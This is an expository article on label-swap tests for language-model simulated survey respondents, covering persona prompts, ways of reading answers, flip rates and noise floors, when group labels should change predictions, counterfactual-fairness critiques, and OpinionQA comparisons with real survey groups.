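# Swapping demographic labels in language-model simulations of opinion

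## Simulated survey respondents and the label-swap test

A simulated survey respondent is a language model that answers a questionnaire in the role of a particular person. A researcher gives the model a description of the person and a question with answer options, then treats the output as that person's answer. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) explains that pollsters who use this method have a model predict what people would have said instead of contacting them. Researchers also use the terms "synthetic respondents" and "silicon samples", and "digital twins" when each simulated respondent copies one real person.

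The description of a simulated respondent nearly always contains labels, words that name a person's group, such as "Republican" or "woman". It may also contain stated content, which is anything the person has already said, such as earlier survey answers, a comment or an argued opinion. In a label swap, a researcher runs the same prompt twice and changes only the label. The difference between the two answers is the swap effect, which measures how much the answer depends on the group when the stated content is fixed. The concern is that a model may represent two people differently because of who they are, even when both said the same thing.

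### Origins and present uses

The practice goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They used OpenAI's GPT-3 and data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They turned each participant's survey answers into a short first-person backstory. For the vote question, the backstory included up to ten items, among them race, gender, age, party, ideology, church attendance and state of residence, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Argyle and colleagues then recorded the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the Republican and Democratic candidates as the next word.

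This works, to the extent that it does, because a language model is a probability distribution over the next word given the words before it. Argyle and colleagues illustrate the point with the openings "Can you come" and "Can you eat": after the former "home" is a likely continuation and "bananas" an unlikely one, and after the latter the odds reverse. A backstory shifts the odds in the same way, only with more text. It also offers a way round an obvious difficulty, which is that the people who write on the internet do not mirror any electorate. If *V* is a vote and *B* a backstory, the overall vote is

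$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

and the two factors can come from different places. A representative survey supplies *P(B)*, the right mix of people. The model has to supply only *P(V | B)*, how someone with a given backstory would vote. Argyle and colleagues called the procedure silicon sampling. Everything then rests on how the model responds to the backstory, and labels make up a good part of any backstory. They were also explicit that they did not expect each simulated person to match the real one. Their target was the distribution over the whole sample.

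Researchers use simulated respondents to pilot studies, compare question wordings, estimate how large a real sample must be, add cases for groups that are hard to recruit, check new questionnaires for bias, and replace human samples to save money (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026, *Plausible but Not Valid*). Commercial pollsters and political campaigns also use the method. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, recounts how the news site Axios cited a figure on trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls AI-generated personas. Axios did not at first disclose that the survey was simulated. Another firm, Prime Radiant, was building synthetic respondents that could suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street in a British mayoral election. Campaigns can also test messages on simulated focus groups, which Karpas (2026) discusses in *Here Come the Synthetic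 Voters*.

Some papers extend simulation from measuring opinion to deliberation and collective decisions. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) describes a hypothetical government agency considering a new tax. To avoid the cost of citizen panels, the agency gives balanced arguments to 10,000 simulated people and records how their views shift. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for absent members of a group trying to agree on a statement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a personalised digital twin that estimates what a citizen would think of policy proposals they have never evaluated, so that people could take part in far more decisions than they have time to study.

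The label matters more in these last cases than in an ordinary poll. A group average can be right even when individual answers are wrong. If a model turns one Republican's support for a bus tax into opposition and another's opposition into support, the Republican total does not change. Such errors may be acceptable in a poll, but not to someone whose proxy has voted the wrong way, even if the proxy answered as a typical member of that person's party would.

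### The persona prompt

A persona prompt tells a model whom to answer as. It is usually a list of traits followed by the question. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) print their full prompt in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. It opens with the task, which is to answer a World Values Survey question from the given persona's point of view. It then states sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity in short sentences that address the model as "you". The prompt instructs the model to choose exactly one option and reply with only its number.

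Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts used in 47 papers and found that they differ mainly in how the model takes on the role and how the prompt signals the group. A prompt can assign the role outright ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or stage an interview in which the respondent has already given her gender and race. It can signal the group with an ordinary descriptor, a form-like entry such as "a person of gender 'female'", or only a name and title such as "Ms. Hernandez", from which the model has to infer the group.

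Some prompts go well beyond demographics. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a person's answers to several other survey questions in the persona. Pew's prompt is probably the fullest current example. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each digital twin received one real panelist's demographic profile, including county of residence, union membership and vote in 2022 and 2024, along with 71 more items from an earlier survey of political attitudes. The prompt, reproduced in Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026), instructs the model to stay consistent with both the role and its prior answers, and cautions that several people with the same profile may answer differently.

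An invented example, much shorter than any of these, is enough to show a label swap. The words in bold are the label.

> You are taking part in a public opinion survey. You are a 52-year-old woman living in Ohio. In politics you consider yourself a **Republican**. Earlier in this survey you said that your city needs more buses and that your own taxes are about right.
>
> Question: Should your city raise its sales tax by half a cent to pay for more buses?
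> (A) Yes (B) No
> Reply with one letter.

Its swapped twin:

> You are taking part in a public opinion survey. You are a 52-year-old woman living in Ohio. In politics you consider yourself a **Democrat**. Earlier in this survey you said that your city needs more buses and that your own taxes are about right.
>
> Question: Should your city raise its sales tax by half a cent to pay for more buses?
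> (A) Yes (B) No
> Reply with one letter.

The woman's two earlier answers are the stated content. They are relevant to the question but don't settle it, because she wants the buses but has not said whether she would pay more for them.

Changing only one label is easy in a prompt this small but takes some care in a detailed profile. Pew's twins include a party, an ideology and a record of past votes, so an experimenter who changed only the party could produce a Democrat who calls herself conservative and voted for Donald Trump. Such people are rare, so the swap would test how a model handles an unusual combination as well as how it handles party. Pew also had a model write a short "expert reflection" on each respondent and appended it to the profile. One reflection begins by calling its subject young, college-educated and urban, so an experimenter who changed only the education field would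 leave the old label in the reflection.

Asking questions in sequence raises a similar problem. Pew's pipeline asks one question at a time and adds each answer to the prompt before asking the next. If a swap changes the answer to question 1, the two prompts for question 2 will differ in more than the label. A clean comparison requires asking each question separately or giving both runs the same earlier answers.

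### Reading the answer

The simpler of two basic ways to get an answer from the model is to record a single reply. Taday Morocho and colleagues take one reply of at most 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) per respondent and question, then use a small program to match it to an option. The role of chance depends on the temperature, a setting that governs how often the model picks something other than its most likely next token. Taday Morocho and colleagues set it low, at 0.3, while Wali and Tayyab set it to 0, so the model always picks the most likely token.

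Instead of sampling a reply, a researcher can read the probabilities the model would have sampled from. In the bus example, the researcher would look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. Argyle and colleagues did this for the vote question, but because a vote can be worded in several ways, they had to combine the probabilities of several words. For 2016 they added up the probabilities of "trump", "donald", "republican" and "conservative", did the same for a list of words pointing to Hillary Clinton, and ignored all other words. For a later set of survey questions, they sampled replies instead, using a prompt formatted as an interview.

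Token probabilities don't always show which option a model would choose. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that many providers return only the top few tokens (20 in OpenAI's interface), so an option may have no reported probability. A model may also begin its reply with "My answer is", in which case the first token reveals little about the choice. Ahnert and colleagues compare eight procedures for obtaining answers. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for running questionnaires on language models, groups such procedures into those that use token probabilities, those that restrict replies to the listed options, and those that allow free replies and classify them in a second step. In one of the restricted procedures, the model writes a percentage for each option. These percentages are generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities.

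A label swap can change the model's answer probabilities without changing its answers at temperature 0. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 for the Republican and 0.80 for the Democrat. The probabilities show a swap effect of 20 percentage points, but the model answers "Yes" both times at temperature 0, so the recorded answers show no effect.

Sampled replies are even harder to interpret. A common summary is the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the label does. If replies follow the model's probabilities, a Republican run and a Democratic run disagree with probability 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.44, and a flip rate of 44% looks large. But two runs of the same Republican prompt would disagree 48% of the time, and two runs of the same Democratic prompt 32%. Their average, 40%, is the noise floor, the rate of disagreement when nothing has changed. Only 4 of the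 44 points are due to the label, so a flip rate for sampled replies is nearly uninterpretable without repeat runs of each prompt. With two answer options, the flip rate always exceeds the average noise floor by exactly (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "Yes" under the two labels. Single replies therefore flip often but hide most of the label's effect, unless the experimenter repeats each prompt often enough to compare the share of "Yes" answers under each label.

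### Four manipulations that look alike

Researchers use at least four methods to vary identity in simulations, and the results of one method can't be used in place of another's. The table shows each method applied to the woman from Ohio.

| Manipulation | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | The woman from Ohio, a Republican, with her two earlier answers | The same woman and answers, now a Democrat |
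| Replaced identity | The woman from Ohio, a Republican | A 24-year-old man from California, a Democrat |
| Removed label | The prompt as printed above | The same prompt without the sentence on party |
| Reattributed comment | "A Republican wrote: 'I would pay more for better buses.' How reasonable is this comment?" | The same comment and question, with "A Democrat wrote" |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė carry out a strict label swap. They take the profile card of a real Lithuanian employee, change only one field (gender, job role or education), and have the model fill in the whole 68-item questionnaire again. Any change in the answers beyond the noise floor is therefore due to that field.

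Replacing a simulated respondent's whole identity is a poor way to isolate the effect of one label. Lutz and colleagues run the same task for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Comparing their Hispanic woman with their White woman changes one label, but comparing her with a White man changes two, and no one can tell from that pair alone which label changed the answer. Names add to the problem because a surname may suggest religion or class as well as ethnicity. The design is better suited to studying how well a model portrays different groups.

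Removing a label yields a baseline. Argyle and colleagues took items out of their backstories one or two at a time, and also tried backstories with a single item left, to find out which items the vote prediction needed. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared the model's answers with and without a persona. A baseline can show which of the two labels in a swap changes the answer. If the probability of "Yes" on the bus question is 0.78 with no party given, 0.60 for the Republican and 0.80 for the Democrat, then nearly all of the difference between the parties comes from the word "Republican". The prompt without a label is not neutral, though, because the remaining text still affects what kind of person the model simulates, and a wish for more buses may already suggest a party.

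In the other three manipulations, the model plays the respondent and predicts what she would say next, and it could use the label, among other things, to infer what the record leaves out. With a reattributed comment, the model instead reads, rates or summarises words that someone has already written. Both tasks can occur within one system. In the consensus groups that Jarrett and colleagues simulate, one model writes the opinion of an absent member, and another reads all the opinions and drafts a statement for the group. A party label could distort the result by changing what the first model writes or how much weight the second gives to an opinion, and swapping the label for one model would not reveal a distortion in the other.

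## When a change of label should change the answer

A swap effect counts as an error only against some standard for how large it ought to be. Write *G* for the group that the label names, *X* for the stated content and *Y* for the opinion a researcher wants to predict. A good predictor gives *P(Y | X, G)*, which is the share holding *Y* among real people who belong to *G* and have said *X*. For two groups *a* and *b*, the correct swap effect is

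$$P(Y \mid X, G=a) - P(Y \mid X, G=b)$$

This difference can be large or zero, depending on the groups and on how much *X* has already revealed about *Y*. The correct result of the same swap can therefore differ between tasks.

### Three tasks

When a prompt contains a label but no stated content, the model has only the group to base its answer on, so the swap effect should equal the real difference between the groups. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a bus tax, a model that estimates 50% for both is wrong, even though treating the parties alike may look fair.

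In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate, as a man or as a woman, how much harm a claim could do to specific groups. Men and women should agree on control claims such as "A circle is round", but earlier opinion research gave reason to expect a gap on claims about abortion. One version of GPT-3.5 rated the abortion claims 3.42 points higher as a woman than as a man, but it also produced a gap of 0.45 points on the control claims. GPT-4 had no gap on the control claims and almost none (0.07 points) on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations, even though the test is lenient. It checks only whether a gap exists, so a gap of 3.42 points on abortion passes even if real men and women differ by far less.

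Predicting a new opinion from a label and earlier answers is a different task. Party may still help predict what the woman from Ohio thinks of the sales tax, because Republicans and Democrats who gave the same two earlier answers as she did may differ on it. But swapping her party label should change the prediction only by the difference between those two groups, not by the gap between all Republicans and all Democrats.

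A model may also have to interpret an opinion that someone has already stated. If a resident writes "I would pay half a cent more in sales tax for better buses", the model should count her as a supporter and summarize her view the same way whatever her party. The label has a legitimate use only where the words are ambiguous. "The council needs to get serious about the bus budget" could be a call for more money or for cuts, and a careful reader who knew the writer's party might use it to decide which. Experiments that put different party labels on identical statements therefore need statements that are clear without the label.

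### How earlier answers shrink the correct effect

In the prediction task, the correct effect of changing the label can fall quickly when the answer to a related question is known. Suppose that 70% of group A and 30% of group B support the tax, and that in both groups 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents answer "yes" to a related question. A "yes" is four times as likely from a supporter as from an opponent, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of support by four. In group A the odds go from 7:3 to 28:3, or a probability of 90%. In group B they go from 3:7 to 12:7, or 63%. The difference between the groups falls from 40 points to 27.

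| Related questions answered "yes" | Support in group A | Support in group B | Correct swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| One | 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| Two | 97% | 87% | 10 points |
| Three | 99% | 96% | 3 points |

If a model still showed a 40-point swap effect after three such answers, the label would have far too much influence, even though the groups really do differ by exactly 40 points.

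The calculation assumes that the answers are independent among supporters and among opponents. If the second question only rewords the first, the second "yes" adds little and the correct effect stays near 27 points. The two answers must also point the same way to shrink the effect. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out, so the groups return to 70% and 30% and the effect is 40 points again, the same as for people with no recorded answers. The odds of support in group A are about 5.4 times those in group B in every row of the table. The effect shrinks in percentage points because answers that agree make the opinion nearly certain in both groups.

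The correct swap effect also changes if an answer is less informative in one group. Suppose that 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents in group B answer "yes" to the related question, perhaps because people there like buses for reasons unconnected with taxes. One "yes" then raises group B only to 39%, while group A still rises to 90%. The correct swap effect grows from 40 points to 51, and after three "yes" answers it is still 40. If the answer is less informative in group A instead, one "yes" brings group A to 78% and group B to 63%, a difference of only 15 points. A swap effect that persists or grows when content is added therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the content.

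For the opposite case, suppose that 75% of group A and 25% of group B want more buses, and that in both groups, 90% of the people who want more buses support the tax and 10% of those who don't want them support it. Total support is again 70% in group A and 30% in group B. But once a person has said whether she wants more buses, knowing her group doesn't help predict whether she supports the tax, so the correct swap effect is zero after that one answer.

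A researcher can't tell these populations apart from group totals. To know the correct effect, she needs records that link each person's answers to their label. The problem is closely related to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how two things are related in individuals from how they are related in groups. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals*, gave the classic demonstration with US census data. Among individuals, being born in the country had a weak positive correlation with being able to read (0.118). Across states, the correlation between the percentage of native-born residents and the percentage of readers was −0.526, so an analyst with only the state figures would have got the sign wrong. Similarly, a model could reproduce every group's total support for the tax and for more buses but still misrepresent how a person's wish for more buses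 is related to her view of the tax.

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the census data in *Revisiting Robinson* and also warned of an "individualistic" fallacy, the error of studying individuals without regard to their surroundings. The parallel error for simulated respondents would be to assume that a person's own answers always make her group irrelevant. That assumption would be badly wrong in the example where an answer means less in group B.

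### Raw and adjusted differences

Most persona prompts list other traits besides the label, and swapping the label leaves those traits unchanged. The raw difference between two groups is then the wrong benchmark, because the groups also differ in those other traits. Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are a standard example, discussed by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, the gap vanished or slightly favoured women, who had applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. If a model predicts admission from a profile listing both sex and department, swapping the sex and keeping the department should hardly change the prediction. A swap effect of nine points would therefore be a mistake, even though it would match the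 raw difference.

The right benchmark is an adjusted difference, between real people who have different labels but share the other traits in the prompt. It should adjust for what the prompt states and for nothing else. Let *U* stand for traits that the prompt leaves out, such as religion in a prompt about a voter's age and party. Then

$$P(Y \mid X, G) = \sum_U P(Y \mid X, G, U)\,P(U \mid X, G)$$

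A demographic label can affect an opinion directly, and it also changes which unstated traits are likely. If churchgoing differs between the parties, then changing "Democrat" to "Republican" in a prompt that does not mention religion should also change the odds that the person goes to church, and with them any opinions that depend on churchgoing. If the prompt states how often she goes, that part of the effect should disappear. Even with a perfect model, then, researchers should expect swapping the same label to have different effects in a profile of three traits and a profile of seventy.

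In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive a formula of this kind to explain a fault in simulated experiments. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health-coaching agents. The agent that uses technical terms may lead the model to simulate a serious athlete, while the other may lead it to simulate a less active man. The researcher meant to test both agents on the same user but has tested them on different ones. This happens because the language model learned from observational data, in which people who have technical conversations about exercise tend to be athletes. To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about traits that no conversation could have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated population has shifted.

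In their experiment this inference is a bias, because talking to a particular agent does not make a real man an athlete. In a label swap, the inference is part of the prediction, provided the inferred trait is more common in the new group. Their diagnostic can still show which traits the model infers from a new label. A researcher could ask both versions of the woman from Ohio about her religion, then check whether the difference in their answers matches the difference among real women with the same stated traits.

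Adjustment has a limit because the more traits a profile contains, the fewer real people combine all of them with the opposite label. A party swap can create a conservative Democrat who voted for Donald Trump, for example. Suppose a survey of 5,000 people includes only 50 of them. If half of the 50 support a policy, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, too wide to judge a swap effect of 10 points. Adding a few more traits to the profile may leave no one to compare. The model still returns an answer, but it is extrapolating, and so is any statistical adjustment that supplies the benchmark. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by swapping labels only in profiles whose traits are reasonably common in both groups.

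### Measuring a swap effect

The flip rate is the easiest measure to report but often the hardest to compare with a benchmark. At temperature 0, even a model with exactly the right probabilities in the worked example produces flip rates far from the true difference between the groups. With no earlier answer, its output is "yes" for group A and "no" for group B, so every such swap flips the answer, although the true difference is 40 points. After one related "yes", its output is "yes" for both groups, so the flip rate is zero, although the true difference is still 27 points.

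Flip rates are easier to interpret when changing the label should have no effect. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) used data on whether people believed various claims, some of them false, and selected claims for which the groups on both sides of a swap had given the same distribution of answers. Flips beyond the noise floor therefore can't reflect a real group difference. Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive to the label than Mistral and Qwen models, and flip rates were highest for education and rural or urban residence. Borah and colleagues point out that on claims not selected this way, a flip may reflect a real correlation. A low flip rate doesn't establish fairness either, since a model may pick up demographic differences indirectly from the beliefs in the prompt.

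For answers on a numerical scale, the natural starting point is the change in each simulated respondent's answer, Δ, averaged over respondents. Two common measures divide that average by different things:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_{\text{human}}} \qquad\qquad d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_{\Delta}}$$

Here *s*<sub>human</sub> is the standard deviation of the answers real people gave, and *s*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation of the changes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report both for their profile swaps. They also give each change a sign according to the direction of the swap, so that changes from "man" to "woman" swaps don't cancel changes from "woman" to "man" swaps.

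Only the shift is on the same scale as a difference between real groups. The paired *d<sub>z</sub>* measures how uniform the reaction is. Suppose human answers have a standard deviation of one point. One model raises its answers by 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the changes, so its shift is 0.1 and its *d<sub>z</sub>* is 1. Another model raises them by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in the changes, so its shift and its *d<sub>z</sub>* are both 0.5. The second model moves answers five times as far but has half the *d<sub>z</sub>*. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to the Lithuanian audit, finds that *d<sub>z</sub>* can also reverse the order of two classes of model in real data. It advises against comparing *d<sub>z</sub>* across models whose answers are not equally noisy.

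A new label can change the distribution of answers without changing the mean, for example by moving half of the respondents from the middle of a five-point scale to one end and half to the other. Measures of the distance between whole distributions detect such a change. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses two of them to compare simulated groups with real ones, and both can also compare answers before and after a swap. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The 1-Wasserstein distance also counts how far they would have to move. If 20% of answers go from "agree" to "strongly agree", total variation is 0.2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 steps. If the same 20% go from "agree" to "strongly disagree", total variation is still 0.2 but the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 steps. The Wasserstein distance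 is therefore better for ordered options, although it treats every step on the scale as equally long.

The distance between the two runs can't show whether the model's answers moved in the right direction. Checking that requires comparing the change in its answers with the real difference between the groups. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) does this with the European Social Survey. Its error measure takes the change in the model's answers when the prompt's group field changes, subtracts the corresponding difference between real groups, and averages the absolute values over swaps and questions. It therefore penalises errors in both direction and size. In a separate analysis of country swaps, covering 216 combinations of country and question, the model's changes had a correlation of 0.66 with the real differences. Among effects above a small threshold, 72% went in the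 right direction.

Correlation does not measure the size of differences, so a model that doubled every real difference would still score a perfect 1. The model's side of the comparison also keeps each respondent's other background details, while the human side is a weighted difference between groups of different people. Unless the weights also balance those details, the benchmark compares an adjusted change with a raw difference, and even a perfect predictor would show some error. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* cautions that editing a prompt field does not identify causal effects of demographics.

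The other measures need a noise floor as much as the flip rate does, because chance alone keeps most of them above zero on average. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, two sets of 20 replies to the same prompt will differ in their share of "yes" by about 13 percentage points on average, so total variation distance will show a change where there was none. Lin and colleagues note the same upward bias in their own use of the distance. The absolute value of *d<sub>z</sub>* is also biased upward. For 100 respondents, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated its floor at about 0.09 from repeat runs, close to the 0.08 expected in theory from chance alone. More simulated replies per prompt lower the floor, but they don't reduce the noise in the human benchmark.

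Neumann and colleagues also tested a possible baseline for such comparisons by asking models for the opinion of an average person as well as those of men and women. The average of a population made up of two groups has to lie between the averages of the groups. Across six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the average-person prompt, the results were compatible with this on at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations. In the other combinations, using the answer for an average person to decide which of two labels caused a swap effect makes little sense.

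### Changing a category and changing a word

Counterfactual fairness, a well-known criterion in research on algorithmic fairness, resembles a label swap but is a different test. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains that the analyst changes the protected attribute in a causal model and then carries the change through to everything the attribute affects. If sex influences choice of department, the counterfactual applicant may have chosen another department, whereas a label swap changes only the word and keeps the department the same. A predictor that ignores the label but relies on the department would show no effect in a label swap, yet could still violate counterfactual fairness.

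The criterion is also poorly suited to simulated surveys. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that it nearly amounts to requiring the same distribution of predictions for every group. That may be a sensible requirement for a lender, but it would erase the differences a simulated survey is meant to measure. A model that had only the label to go on and met this requirement would predict the same level of support for the bus tax in groups A and B, even though their support differs by 40 points.

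A deeper objection to both counterfactual fairness and the label swap is that a social category cannot change alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes this argument about race. In the standard statistical account, a cause is something that could have been different while the individual's past stayed the same. She considers how inaugurating Hillary Clinton instead of Donald Trump would have affected the number of people riding the Washington Metro that day. Clinton could have been inaugurated only if many earlier events, perhaps including voter turnout, had been different. Changing a person's race would require even more of the past to change. Race shapes where people live, how they are schooled and how others treat them from birth, so a white Eddie Murphy with an otherwise identical life is not a coherent possibility.

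In their work on sex and machine learning, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one causal link and leave the rest intact. The Berkeley diagram has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission, as if sex were merely a physical trait with separate social consequences. They argue that many of these consequences are part of what sex is as a social status, so the analyst has no separate trait to change. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that counterfactual methods may require an incoherent theory of categories such as race. The objection is weaker for party affiliation because adults do change parties, though they often change other opinions when they do.

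In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. An audit study does this by sending employers matching applications under names that suggest different races. The experimenter changes the signal of race, not the applicant's race, and the employer is the one who receives the treatment. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. Anything settled before then, such as the applicant's schooling, can stay fixed without contradiction.

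A label swap fits this design better than any audit of people, because the model receives the treatment directly, as a word. An employer can read an application for the first time only once, so an audit has to compare averages over many employers. A researcher can give the same model both prompts, as often as she likes, and observe both outcomes, so an experiment can settle whether the word changed the output. The result is specific to that word, however. Kohler-Hausmann points out that the perception approach assumes it doesn't matter how the perception arises, but a model may well react differently to "Hispanic woman" and to "Ms. Hernandez".

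It is harder to tell what the word changes inside the comparison, because a cue can change how people perceive everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer the perception approach with a story about a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips. In one version she has a pointed hat and warts, and in the other a flat hat and no warts. The gestures are identical, but viewers see a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself in the second. They cite evidence that real cues also change perception. Names that Americans associate with Black people trigger beliefs about income and criminal record, and observers are more likely to see a shove as violent when they think the person shoving is Black.

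A party label may also change how a model interprets the stated content of a prompt. "My city needs more buses" might lead a model to simulate a committed advocate of public spending under one party label and a frustrated commuter under the other. The experimenter has held the words fixed but not what the model infers from them, so the effect of a swap combines the label's direct influence with its influence on how the model interprets the words. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers cannot use statistical methods to decide which beliefs associated with a cue are fair to act on. Researchers have to defend that choice on other grounds.

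Whether changing a simulated respondent's label should change the model's answer depends largely on the task. If the model has to predict an opinion no one has asked about, an inference from the label is justified to the extent that it holds among real people with the same record. But if the task is to rate how reasonable a written comment is, the model's guesses about the writer's other opinions should not affect the rating, even if they are accurate.

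## How simulated groups compare with real survey groups

The most direct way to check whether a model's use of labels matches real group differences is to simulate many members of each group, ask them questions that real members have already answered, and compare the answers group by group. Researchers who do this write some prompts that describe Republicans and others that describe Democrats, rather than swapping labels, and then see whether the simulated parties differ as the real parties do.

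### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, and much of this work has followed their approach. The questions came from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, automation, race and family life. They also used Pew's records of how respondents answered, and split those answers by 60 US groups covering party, ideology, religion, income, education, age and other traits. They tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all long since superseded.

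For each question, Santurkar and colleagues took the model's token probabilities as its distribution of answers, leaving out any option to refuse. They then scored the model's distribution *D<sub>m</sub>* against the distribution *D<sub>G</sub>* of answers from a group of people:

$$A(D_m, D_G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q),\,D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

*Q* is the set of questions, *N<sub>q</sub>* is the number of options for question *q*, and *W* is the 1-Wasserstein distance with the options numbered in order. The largest possible distance is *N<sub>q</sub>* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. On a question with four options, a score of 0.8 means that answers would have to move an average of 0.6 steps to make the two distributions match.

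Representativeness is this score when the prompt contains the question and no persona. On it, all 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained only to predict text came closest to people with low incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's later models, also trained on human ratings of their answers, came closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. The newest, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for people who call themselves very conservative. All nine models scored low for widowed people and those aged 65 or over.

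Steerability is the score when the prompt does name a group. Santurkar and colleagues supplied the label in three ways:

- as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, in Pew's own wording (QA);
- as a free-text answer to a biographical question, such as one about party (BIO);
- as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group (PORTRAY).

For each question they kept whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers:

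$$S_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\max_{c\,\in\,\{\text{QA, BIO, PORTRAY}\}} A\big(D_m(q;c),\,D_G(q)\big)$$

This rule is generous because a researcher without survey data would not know which prompt to choose, and the best of three scores tends to beat a single score even if the label has no systematic effect.

The steering test covered 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. The table gives steered scores for six of the groups and four of the models. The first model, davinci, had no training on human ratings.

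| Group named in the prompt | davinci | j1-grande-v2-beta | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| Republican | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.748 |
| Less than high school | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| College graduate | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0.742 |
| Atheist | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.756 |
| Protestant | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.818 | 0.739 |

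Naming the group helped every model except the smallest, but only modestly. In most cases the scores of all groups rose by about the same factor, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. With the group named, the scores of AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta ranged from 0.809 for atheists to 0.882 for people who had not finished high school. Scores varied least across groups for text-davinci-002, but still ranged from 0.795 for Muslims to 0.828 for Asian Americans. The experiment did not include age groups, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) points out, so it could not show whether a label would help with the over-65s.

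Neither score measures a swap effect. Suppose again that 70% of group A and 30% of group B support the bus tax. A model that puts support at 50% in both groups is off by 20 points in each and scores 0.8 for both. A model that puts support at 90% in group A and 10% in group B is also off by 20 points in each, so it gets the same scores. The label has no effect in the first model and twice the correct effect in the second. High steerability rules out large errors of either kind, but a middling score doesn't show whether the label's effect is too small or too large.

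Santurkar and colleagues found signs that text-davinci-003 exaggerated agreement within groups. The model typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. It put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. The model left out the disagreement among Democrats, which a comparison of only the most common answers would have missed.

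### Describing a group and simulating its members

Part of the poor match between simulated and real groups came from how researchers read the models' answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested models on material that included 100 of the divisive OpinionQA questions, for which the models simulated Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. The researchers either read the models' choices from token probabilities or had the models write a percentage for each option. Across all tests, GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.55 with token probabilities and 0.23 with written percentages. Giving every option an equal share, without a model, produced a distance of 0.36.

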